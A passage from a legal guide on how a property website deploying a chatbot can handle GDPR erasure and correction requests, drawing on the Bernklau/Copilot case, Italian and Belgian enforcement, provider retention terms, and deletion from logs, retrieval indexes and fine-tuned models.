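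### Martin Bernklau and Microsoft Copilot

In both noyb cases, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot. A German case from 2024 is closer to the property website's situation. In that case, Microsoft's Copilot combined Bing search results with OpenAI's technology, according to a guest in a television report transcribed by the video platform alugha.

Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it presented his articles. It described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. It also gave his full address, phone number and directions to his home. Bernklau had reported on such cases in court for decades, and the chatbot apparently confused him with the defendants, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

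Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors rejected it because no real person had written the accusations. He also went to Bavaria's data protection authority, which contacted Microsoft. The accusations disappeared but returned three days later. Microsoft referred to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Bernklau hired a lawyer.

The reports don't cover what Microsoft changed or why the change stopped working. A block on certain questions could explain the failure, since other wordings or new search results could get around it. The failure is discouraging for smaller deployers, because Microsoft ran the search engine and had far more money and engineers than a property website.

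Deleting sources would not have been a good solution either. Bernklau's articles may all have been accurate, but the system wrongly combined his name with their contents. In the website's case, a page about a fraud trial in which the surveyor was an expert witness could cause the same kind of error. The website would have to search its retrieval index for such pages as well as for pages that actually accuse him.

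News coverage eventually changed Copilot's answer in one test. For *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was. Copilot drew on the broadcaster's report and answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a convicted child molester. This single query is some evidence that a correct source in the search results can correct an answer without any change to the weights, but the new answer still put Bernklau's name next to the crimes.

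### What this means for the website's chatbot

The words about purpose may help OpenAI, but they count against the property website, which offers its chatbot to help home buyers find reliable professionals. For that purpose, a false claim that someone was struck off is plainly inaccurate, and the website can hardly argue that its chatbot was only producing plausible text. That argument would be stronger for a website that offered a chatbot for writing bedtime stories.

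The website also can't claim, as OpenAI did, that correction is impossible, because it can add the surveyor's true professional status to its retrieval index and filter out the fraud claim, whatever the model has stored. Whether these steps are legally sufficient is uncertain, but they are reasonable, and a firm that takes neither would struggle to show that it took "every" reasonable step.

Guidance for organisations that use AI from the DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, includes a section on checking results for accuracy. An employee can check a letter that a model has drafted, but nobody can check thousands of live replies before buyers receive them, so the website has to test its chatbot in advance and limit the topics it covers. After correcting the fraud claim, it should repeat the test over several weeks with varied questions, because in Bernklau's case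 a test on the first day alone would have wrongly suggested that the correction had worked.

The website should also consider notifying the people who have already received the claim. A private person can be a recipient under Article 19, so the duty to notify recipients of a correction may cover them. The website can identify at least one, the buyer who sent the surveyor the screenshot. If its records show which other logged-in buyers got the same reply, a short message to them would help the surveyor's reputation more than any change to the model.

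The website should not send the surveyor a template reply like the one Holmen received. It can tell him that the claim was false, what the chatbot now says about him, which buyers it has informed and when it will test again. It should also admit that it can't change the model and that the claim could return in different words, and ask him to report it if it does.

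## Enforcement against chatbot providers in Italy and Belgium

While the noyb complaints are pending in Ireland, authorities in Italy and Belgium have decided cases against companies that run chatbots. In 2023, Italy's regulator told OpenAI to let people have false data about themselves corrected or erased, which is close to what the surveyor wants from the property website. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

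### The 2023 block and the conditions for lifting it

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's supervisory authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the Garante cited the leak and concerns about legal basis, transparency and age checks. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

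On 11 April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to offer people a tool for correcting inaccurate personal data about them in ChatGPT's outputs, or for erasing the data where correction was not feasible. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media. For training, it had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis and choose either consent or legitimate interest. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) quote this condition in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, a complaint about a different chatbot.

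The condition on correction requires a provider to erase a false statement it cannot correct. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante announced that OpenAI had introduced a way to have inaccurate information erased but considered correction technically impossible for the time being. A year later, OpenAI gave Schrems much the same answer about correcting his birthday.

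ChatGPT returned 17 days after the Garante set its conditions, far too soon for OpenAI to have retrained a large language model. The erasure OpenAI offered in April 2023 therefore almost certainly worked by blocking outputs or keeping data out of later training. The Garante let the service return anyway, so it seems to have tolerated suppression, at least for a while. This only weakly supports treating suppression as erasure, because the Garante did not rule on that question.

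OpenAI responded to the intervention within weeks by introducing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Chiara (2025), in a report on Italy for the *European Data Protection Law Review*, adds that OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, let users permanently delete their accounts, and linked its privacy policy to a form for objecting to training. The opt-out doesn't help the surveyor, because it covers users' conversations and his address probably came from a web page. An objection is more useful to him, but it doesn't by itself change a model that OpenAI has already trained.

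### The €15 million decision

The Garante continued its investigation after the ban ended. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and published it in December. As well as the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public awareness campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the infringements that the Garante alleged:

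- OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models.
- It did not notify the Garante of the data breach of March 2023.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for verifying users' ages.
- It did not run the media campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

None of these was a refusal to correct or erase someone's data. The decision would have helped the surveyor only indirectly, because unlawful training on his pages would give him a ground for erasure.

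OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the campaign, and it also suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, and the court's full reasoning became public on 28 May.

### Why the Rome court annulled it

The court considered only OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. Under Article 56, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment, such as a subsidiary, becomes its lead authority in cross-border cases, and the others have to work through it. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. If a company has no such establishment, every national authority can act against it.

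OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, and it acquired one while the Garante was investigating.

| Date | The Garante's case | OpenAI in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | | OpenAI incorporates an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans the processing | |
| January 2024 | It opens formal proceedings | |
| 15 February 2024 | | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and becomes lead authority |
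| 2 November 2024 | It adopts the €15 million decision | |

The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that set up or move their main establishment during a case. Under that opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante had started its case lawfully but should have handed the file to the DPC in February 2024.

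The Garante replied that the infringements it punished had ended before that date, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. It had sent the DPC its documents on those. The court rejected this distinction, partly because the EDPB had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which implies that it can arise with others. The Garante also invoked the principle that an act is governed by the law in force when it occurred. The court answered that the law had not changed, only a fact about OpenAI.

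The court's reliance on one adverb in a non-binding opinion is not very persuasive. Its better argument was that if jurisdiction depended on whether an infringement was continuing, an authority would have to examine the infringement before knowing whether it was allowed to. Other national authorities had also sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, so Italy was alone in its reading. ADVANT Nctm acknowledges that the Garante's position had some logic, and the court split the legal costs because the questions were new.

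A drawback of the rule is that a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI created the subsidiary four days after the data leak but six days before the ban, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives.

The one-stop shop has exceptions, but the court found none of them in OpenAI's case. A national authority can take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, and it can act if the lead authority declines the case. It can also handle a complaint that substantially affects people only in its own country. The surveyor could try this last exception if he complains about the provider, since a false claim about a local surveyor mostly harms him and local buyers. But the lead authority may choose to take such a case, and a complaint about how the provider trained its model affects people throughout Europe.

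### What the annulled decision can still be cited for

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, nor did it clear the company. ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to pass to the DPC, which may or may not pursue them. In March 2026 the Garante was waiting for the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no appeal after the annulment.

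This affects the check that the EDPB expects of deployers. If the property website's provider is OpenAI, the website can't treat the Italian decision as a finding that still stands. But recording only that a court overturned the fine would be careless, because the court's reason had nothing to do with training. A useful note would include the allegation, the annulment and its ground, and the legal basis the provider now relies on. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* calls the Garante's underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits". That is one commentator's opinion, but it's a reason to ask the provider more questions.

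The court annulled only the decision of November 2024, not the conditions the Garante imposed in April 2023, when OpenAI had no lead authority. Those conditions still show what a regulator once demanded of a provider, but they do not bind other providers, let alone their customers.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. Regulators have achieved more through negotiation and urgent action. In June 2024, the DPC got Meta to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta resumed almost a year later, it had made objecting easier and added measures to de-identify data and filter outputs. In August 2024, the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to permanently stop using them. A deployer that rents a model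 from one of these companies can benefit from such changes without doing anything. However, the changes help mainly with the next model, not the current one, which contains the surveyor's address.

### Fines on the makers of Replika and Character.AI

Italy has also acted against smaller companies whose product is the chatbot itself. In February 2023 the Garante blocked Replika, an AI companion app. Its maker, the American company Luka, then temporarily banned erotic role-play, as SAICC's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* mentions. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of the block, the company had identified no legal basis for Replika's data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages.

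PogoWasRight's *The Italian Supervisory Authority fines Luka*, a repost of the official notice, refers to the legal bases for processing throughout the "entire lifecycle" of the generative AI system behind Replika. The Garante left these to a separate inquiry, so it could fine Luka for how the company ran the app without first determining what the model contained or how it was trained.

A company that builds on someone else's model should expect the same treatment. The property website can't answer a complaint about its own privacy notice by pointing out that another firm trained the model. The case offers much less guidance on erasing the surveyor's address from the weights, because the fine did not depend on erasure. Anyone relying on the Replika fine should also check whether Luka has challenged it in court, since OpenAI's fine lasted only 16 months.

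The Garante has since fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI. *IT Trends & Tips for Users*, a newsletter from the IT firm fame systems, gives the amount as €158,000 and lists the objections as opaque privacy notices, missing Italian translations, unclear legal bases and poor protection for minors. These again mainly concern how the company ran its service.

### Belgium's decision on training with conversations

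On 17 November 2026 Belgium's Autorité de protection des données published a decision against the maker of an app for building personalised chatbots. The complainants argued that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run its chatbots. In its notice, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the authority distinguishes between ordinary conversation data and sensitive data.

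For ordinary data, the authority accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training. It considered that the company had a legitimate reason to make its chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, and needed the conversations to do this. Chatbot users can reasonably expect such training, and the company had put several safeguards in place.

The company needed users' explicit consent to use their sensitive data and had not obtained it. It had also told users too little about how it used both ordinary and sensitive data, although it updated its privacy policy on ordinary data during the case. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to fix its training on sensitive data and what it told users about that training. After that, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of these two breaches it has not fixed. It has 30 days to appeal.

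The Belgian notice names neither the company nor the model behind the app. The facts resemble those in a complaint that Dewitte and De Ketelaere sent to the Belgian authority in April 2023 about Chai, an American app on which users build and share chatbots. They argued that the Belgian authority could decide the case by itself because Chai Research had no relevant establishment in the EU. The resemblance suggests that the decision is about Chai but doesn't prove it.

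In 2023 Chai used GPT-J 6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that Nolte and colleagues also used in their Macron experiment. If the Belgian decision is about Chai, its maker could start from an open model and change the weights itself, which the property website can't do. The app may well have since moved to other models.

Dewitte and De Ketelaere also tried to divide responsibility between Chai and EleutherAI. They considered EleutherAI the controller for training GPT-J and argued that it had no legal basis for using so much web data. They asked the authority to investigate web scraping because apps like Chai depend on it, although their complaint was not directed against EleutherAI. For users' conversations, they proposed that EleutherAI was either Chai's processor or a joint controller. Neither role fits well if Chai ran its own copy of the model, because EleutherAI would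 then have received no conversations.

The authority's notice deals only with data from the app's users. It doesn't mention erasure, retraining or the web pages used to train the base model. The company could presumably comply in future by asking users for explicit consent or by keeping sensitive data out of its training. It is less clear what happens to a diagnosis that the model has already memorised. The user could ask for its erasure on the ground that the company processed it unlawfully, and the company would face the same questions about retraining and filters as any other provider.

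Separating the two kinds of data is harder than the decision suggests. If the property website fine-tuned a model on 50,000 conversations with home buyers, and 2% revealed something sensitive, such as a buyer needing a ground-floor flat because of multiple sclerosis, 1,000 conversations would contain sensitive data. A classifier that found 95% of them would still leave 50 in the training data. The website would do better to leave buyers' conversations out of training unless it has a strong reason to use them.

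Users can't consent on behalf of the people they mention, as when a buyer types that the surveyor has epilepsy. The argument about reasonable expectations is also weaker for the surveyor, who may never have used the chatbot. The DPC raised a similar concern in its statement of 4 December 2026, pointing out that people who write to the user of an AI agent are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages. It told the companies concerned not to train on sensitive data unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

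### What a deployer with only API access can expect

No European authority appears to have ordered a deployer with only API access to act on data in its provider's weights. In 2023 the Garante addressed its demand for correction or erasure to OpenAI, which had the weights, and left the method open. The Belgian order concerns a company that trained its own model. Ordering the property website to change weights it can't access would also be pointless.

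An authority can instead order the website to take a step it can carry out. In Belgium, the authority's Litigation Chamber can order a company to comply with a person's request and impose periodic penalties, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). If the surveyor and the website are both Belgian, the chamber could order the website to keep his address out of the chatbot's replies and impose a penalty for each day it fails to comply. The website could meet such an order with an output filter, whereas an order to remove the address from the whole service might force it to change models or switch the chatbot off. If the website finished the filter two months late, it would owe about €60,000 at the rate in the November decision.

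The Rome ruling gives the website's operator little protection, because OpenAI's lead authority is not automatically the lead authority for its customers. An operator whose only office is in Antwerp answers to the Belgian authority for its own processing, even if it also serves Dutch buyers. By contrast, a deployer with no establishment in the EU may have to deal with several national authorities at once.

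The lead-authority rules don't bind civil courts either. In a German case against a deployer, a federation of consumer organisations sued Snap over My AI. Before first using it, people had to click "Okay" on a notice which mentioned that Snap could use what they typed to personalise advertising. Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, reports that the Cologne Regional Court barred Snap from using the chats for advertising without a legal basis. Snap could be sued over its own use of the chats even though it had built My AI on another company's model.

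In March 2025 the EDPB also launched a coordinated review of erasure in general, in which 32 authorities set out to check how controllers respond to requests and apply the exceptions. A small deployer can prepare for these checks without changing a model, because they concern procedure. The property website should be able to show when the surveyor wrote, what it searched, what it removed or blocked, and why it could do no more. If it also forwarded his request to the provider, it should keep the provider's answer, which the surveyor will need if he takes the rest of his complaint to Ireland.

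## Deleting the deployer's own copies: prompts, logs, search indexes and fine-tuned models

The property website can delete many copies of the surveyor's data without changing the base model. These copies may be in old conversations, in its search index or in a model it fine-tuned. Some are on the provider's computers, so the website depends on the provider to delete them on time. In 2025 a New York court stopped OpenAI from deleting such copies for four and a half months.

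### The preservation order in The New York Times v OpenAI

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. They feared that OpenAI was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT's replies could be evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. But she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that privacy laws around the world provide for such deletions.

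By May OpenAI had not told the court whether it would voluntarily preserve this data. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. A few days later the court refused to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" in its objection of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025).

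According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered data from ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and from API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with a zero data retention agreement, because it does not store their prompts or replies after processing a request. A property website using the API with default settings would have been affected.

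The parties agreed in October to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for user requests originating in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, a few of them Spanish or British, wherever the requests came from.

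It is unclear where an API customer's request originates. A home buyer in Ghent may type a question into a website, but OpenAI receives it from the website's server, which could be in Virginia.

On 22 October OpenAI announced that it would not hand the remaining data to the Times or the court "at this time". The publishers also wanted other conversations. The Decoder reports that they demanded to search 120 million, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes a court order to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed, which OpenAI opposed on privacy grounds. These need not include deleted conversations, because OpenAI still had many billions that nobody had deleted. It is harder to remove details that identify someone like the surveyor, whose name appears in the text of a conversation and not in the user's account details.

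The order made some European firms' promises untrue. Suppose the website had told a surveyor on 20 May 2025 that OpenAI would delete its logs about him by 19 June. The court had already forbidden the deletion, but OpenAI did not publish its explanation until 5 June. OpenAI would have kept the logs until the autumn. According to The Decoder, some companies considered the order a potential breach of contract by OpenAI.

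OpenAI did not directly answer whether the order violated the GDPR. It said that it had to follow the law, but was challenging the Times' demand because the demand did not fit its privacy standards. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI had a better argument under the exception for legal claims, but it would have been keeping customers' logs for its own lawsuit, which fits badly with a processor's role of acting on customers' instructions.

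### What the processor contract covers

Besides helping with people's requests and deleting the data when the service ends, the processor must agree in the Article 28 contract to keep the data confidential and secure, and to get permission before passing them to subcontractors. It must also agree to help with data breaches and let the controller check its compliance. Large providers publish standard terms, usually called a data processing addendum, which a small customer accepts by using the service.

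OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. If the surveyor writes to OpenAI about data it processes for the website, OpenAI must tell the website and may redirect him there. It won't answer him without the website's permission. OpenAI helps customers respond to requests "in so far as this is possible", but customers are responsible for settings such as retention periods. When the contract ends, OpenAI returns or deletes the data as the customer instructs, "unless retention of Customer Data is required under applicable laws".

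Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, effective 24 February 2025, Anthropic forwards requests promptly and gives customers "reasonable and timely assistance". It deletes their data within 30 days of the end of the contract, but can keep data it needs to meet legal requirements, resolve a dispute with the customer or "combat harmful use of the Services". Google's equivalent is its Cloud Data Processing Addendum.

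These exceptions are broader than the one in Article 28, which lets a processor keep data after the contract only if EU or national law requires it. "Applicable laws" could include an American court order like the one in 2025. OpenAI's European customers contract with its Irish subsidiary, but that company can transfer data to affiliates outside Europe. The addendum does require OpenAI to tell the customer, where it legally can, before a law forces it to depart from the customer's instructions. The website should ask for these notices by email, because it may have to correct what it has told people.

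Neither addendum covers personal data in the base model. OpenAI's duties apply to personal data that it processes on the customer's behalf, whereas any address in the weights came from OpenAI's own training. Anthropic's addendum covers data submitted "by or for Customer", which might not include an address that first appeared in a reply. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do cover such an address, because they make replies the customer's confidential information. Anthropic must destroy this information promptly on request, except for backup copies and data it keeps to comply with the law.

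### How long providers keep API data

The three providers' terms differ most on retention. The table summarises the defaults in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission or instruction |
| Ordinary retention | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Up to 24 hours in a cache, up to 90 days in abuse logs |
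| Zero retention | Needs approval and excludes some features | Needs approval and excludes the newest models | Customer has to change several settings |

OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since 1 March 2023, according to its *Your data* page. It keeps prompts and replies in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. How long it keeps other copies depends on the endpoint. The Responses endpoint stores replies for "at least 30 days" by default, so the website should turn this storage off unless it needs it. The Conversations endpoint keeps them until the customer deletes them.

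Under Anthropic's terms, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." But the company's *Service Specific Terms* let a customer waive this by joining a development partner programme. The website should check that nobody on its staff has switched on such an option with any provider, because it could not remove the surveyor's data from the next base model.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API content, but its *API and data retention* says Anthropic does not retain conversations by default, except for certain models. The website should plan for 30 days. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation as violating its usage policy, Anthropic can keep the conversation for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

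Google promises not to train on customers' data "without your prior permission or instruction" (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*). Its models cache inputs for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables caching (Google Cloud, *Data governance*). Google may keep logged prompts for up to 90 days, but customers can ask to opt out (Google Cloud, *Abuse monitoring*).

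Zero retention would suit the surveyor best, but it is becoming less available. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention so that it can detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Under the service terms, this rule overrides any earlier promise of zero retention. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their own internal business applications, but a public chatbot for home buyers probably wouldn't qualify. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

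OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes another approach, in which conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls and automated software checks them for misuse without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic is introducing a similar option. This approach keeps the surveyor's data away from the provider, but it gives the website one more store of conversations to search and delete from.

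### Logs, caches, memory and backups

The website's conversation logs are ordinary records, so it can search them for the surveyor's name, common misspellings and his address. It shouldn't delete the logs immediately, because it first has to use them to find which buyers received the fraud claim and send them corrections. The surveyor may also want copies as evidence for a defamation case. If so, Article 18 lets him ask the website to restrict its use of the logs instead of erasing them.

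To save money, the website might cache its replies to common questions and reuse them. If its filter checks only new replies, a cached one could still give a buyer the surveyor's address, so the website should clear the cache when it switches on the filter. The provider's cache needs less attention because OpenAI discards cached prompt data after 24 hours at most.

A chatbot with user memory, like Snap's My AI, may also have summarised the claim. A buyer's profile might contain the sentence "Has ruled out this surveyor because of fraud". The software could add that sentence to the prompt whenever the buyer returns, and the model would repeat the accusation even if it had never memorised it. Deleting the original conversation doesn't remove the summary, so the website has to search conversations and summaries separately.

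Backups are harder to erase data from because the software usually saves a whole database at once, and editing one record in every saved copy could damage the copies. A practical solution is to let the backups expire unedited on a short schedule and use them only to recover from a failure. The website's operator also needs a list of deleted record numbers so that, after restoring a backup from before the deletion, it can delete those records again before the chatbot uses them. The GDPR has no special exemption for backups, so the operator should tell the surveyor when the last copy expires.

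### Chunks and embeddings in a retrieval index

Deleting a person from the website's directory of surveyors takes more care than deleting them from a table with one row per person. Software cuts the directory's documents into passages, called chunks. It turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores both in a vector database. To find passages relevant to a buyer's question, it compares the question's embedding with the stored ones.

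Germany's data protection authorities issued joint guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems through the Datenschutzkonferenz, titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They state that a controller can address and delete each database entry directly, unlike information in a model. People have rights over the prompts, replies, source documents and vector database, whether or not the model contains personal data. The authorities consider access, rectification and erasure generally achievable for these parts, but "largely unsolved" for language models.

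Deleting an address from a search index means removing the chunk of text that contains it, the chunk's embedding and the passage in the source document. If the passage remains in the source document, the address will return when the software next rebuilds the index.

Chunks often overlap so that a sentence cut off in one can appear whole in the next. Suppose the software divides a directory page of 2,400 characters into chunks covering characters 1 to 1,000, 801 to 1,800 and 1,601 to 2,400. If the surveyor's address is at characters 850 to 900, the first two chunks both contain it. The website should therefore search the text of every chunk for the address and delete every match.

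If the website keeps its index with the provider, it has to delete the uploaded file and the vector store separately. OpenAI keeps both until the customer deletes them, even under zero retention, and vector store objects then stay on its servers for another 30 days. The provider's logs may also still contain the surveyor's entry from recent prompts, because the software sent the text to the provider each time it retrieved the entry.

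The German authorities mostly assume that one organisation runs the whole system on its own computers, which the website does not do, but an API customer can still use one of their suggestions. If the facts come from the directory, the model needs to supply only the language, so the website can choose a smaller model, which may have memorised less about people. The authorities also suggest instructing the model to answer only from the documents, but warn that it may still rely on what it learned in training, particularly when that conflicts with the documents.

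### Fine-tuned models

A website operator that fine-tunes a model through an API has more responsibility than one that only uses a base model, because it chooses the training examples and the purpose. Anthropic's service terms treat such examples as the customer's content. The provider runs the training and hosts the resulting weights, but the operator can order both the training and the deletion of those weights.

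Suppose the website fine-tuned a model on 5,000 old conversations to make its replies friendlier, and two of them contained the surveyor's address. Removing him takes several steps:

1. Delete the two conversations from the website's own copy of the training examples, and from any examples it set aside for testing.
2. Upload the corrected file and fine-tune a new model from the provider's original base model. Starting from the old tuned model would carry over whatever it had memorised.
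3. Test the new model and switch the chatbot to it.
4. Delete the old model, including intermediate versions, along with the old file and training job. OpenAI keeps files and training jobs until the customer deletes them.

CNIL's argument that retraining may cost too much is much weaker here. If each conversation has 400 tokens and training runs through the file three times, the provider processes 6 million tokens. At an invented price of €20 per million, retraining costs €120, plus staff time for testing. The website could also delete the tuned model and go back to the base model, though its replies would be less friendly.

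This removes only what the website added. If the base model had already memorised the surveyor's address from the web, the new tuned model may produce it too. The website can check by asking the base model and both tuned models the same questions. If only the old tuned model gives the address, fine-tuning was probably the source. If the provider has retired the original base model, the website would have to tune a newer one and test it from scratch.

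A firm that fine-tunes a model for style rarely needs real names in the training data. Replacing the surveyors' names with invented ones before training would have avoided the problem for every surveyor, including those who never complain.

### One request from 3 March to 3 April

Suppose the surveyor's request arrives on 3 March. The website uses OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint, which by default keeps only the 30-day abuse logs and a short-lived cache. The website's directory, hosted in an OpenAI vector store, contains his home address. The website also has the fine-tuned model described above. It makes nightly backups and keeps each for 35 days. The buyer had the conversation shown in the screenshot on 20 February.

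| Date | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The website records the request and confirms receipt | Everything |
| 4 March | It blocks the address in replies, clears its cache, and replaces his directory entry with one that omits the address and states his professional status | The deleted index entry on OpenAI's servers until 3 April |
| 5 March | It finds the buyers who received the fraud claim, sends them corrections, and gives him any copies he wants | The conversation logs |
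| 8 March | It deletes the logs and user memories that contain his address or the claim | Backups up to the night of 7 March, which expire by 11 April |
| 15 March | It switches to a newly tuned model and deletes the old one with its training file | Whatever the base model memorised |
| 22 March | OpenAI's log of the buyer's conversation expires | Logs of later conversations and tests |
| 25 March | The website runs a final test | OpenAI's log of the test until 24 April |
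| 1 April | It sends the surveyor its reply | Backups, recent provider logs, the base model and the entry in the website's filter |
| 3 April | The deadline passes, and the deleted index entry leaves OpenAI's servers | The same, apart from the index entry |

The deadline is for telling the surveyor what the website has done, but Article 17 also requires erasure "without undue delay". The website should ask OpenAI to delete the relevant log entries early, and keep the reply. If OpenAI refuses, a regulator might accept a delay of a few weeks in erasing entries from a log that exists to detect abuse, but the website can't be certain.

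The dates would differ with other providers. Google keeps abuse logs for 90 days, so a logged prompt from the final test could remain until 23 June. Anthropic would normally delete it by 24 April, but could keep a flagged conversation for two years. Under a zero retention agreement, the provider would keep no ordinary conversation logs.

The website's filter runs after the provider has generated a reply, so if the base model still produces the address, the provider's log contains it even though the buyer never receives it. Each such reply starts another 30-day retention period. The website can reduce this by having its own server refuse requests for home addresses before they reach the provider. Without zero retention, however, it can't promise that the address will never appear in the provider's logs again.

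The reply of 1 April should therefore cover the following:

- The website treated his letter as a request to erase his address and correct the fraud claim.
- It removed his address from the directory on 4 March and deleted the conversations about him on 8 March.
- It replaced the fine-tuned model on 15 March.
- Old backups will expire by 11 April, and OpenAI's log of the final test by 24 April, unless the law or a safety investigation requires OpenAI to keep it longer.
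- The website keeps his address in its filter, only to stop the chatbot from giving it out.
- The chatbot now has his correct professional status, and the website has sent corrections to the buyers it could identify.
- OpenAI's base model may still contain his address. The website can't change that model and doesn't consider itself the controller of its training.
- He can send the website any new reply that contains the address or the claim.
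- He can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

The website doesn't need the two-month extension just because some copies expire after 3 April. It can answer on time, say when the remaining copies will expire, and write again on 24 April to confirm which copies have been deleted. If a court orders the provider to preserve its logs in the meantime, the website should tell him.

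## Passing a request along the supply chain: the Proximus ruling and shared liability

The property website has deleted its own copies of the surveyor's address and filters it out of its chatbot's answers. But the chatbot's provider might release a new model that writes the address in a form the filter misses. In October 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar problem with phone directories in *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit*.

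### How a deleted phone number came back

Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, publishes phone directories. Other operators regularly send it their subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and it passes these on to another directory publisher. A code in each record shows whether the details are public (NNNNN) or confidential (XXXXX).

On 13 January 2019, a customer of another operator, Telenet, asked Proximus to keep his details out of its directories and those of other publishers, and Proximus changed his code accordingly. On 31 January, Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark his details as confidential. Proximus's software imported the update automatically, and his number went back into the directories.

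The man noticed in August. Proximus removed the number again the same day, asked Google to delete the links, and told him that its monthly updates had informed the other publishers. He also complained to the Belgian data protection authority, which fined Proximus €20,000 in July 2020. Proximus appealed, and the Brussels appeal court referred questions to the CJEU.

Proximus argued that the man had asked for rectification, not erasure. The CJEU disagreed, because his data was correct and he wanted it withdrawn. It made no difference that Proximus had responded by changing a code in its database. A firm that relies on an output filter can cite this, because the code, like a filter, hid data that Proximus still held. *Google Spain* is a less close match for a chatbot, because a newspaper held the original there. But the CJEU decided only what kind of request the man had made, not whether Proximus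 could keep his record indefinitely.

The directories needed subscribers' consent, which people usually gave once, to their own operator. Telenet, Proximus and the other publishers all relied on that one consent. The CJEU held that the man could therefore withdraw it by contacting any of them. If he had to find and contact every publisher, withdrawing consent would be much harder than giving it, which the GDPR forbids. An authority can require the firm he contacts to inform:

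- the operator that supplied his details, so that it corrects the list it sends out;
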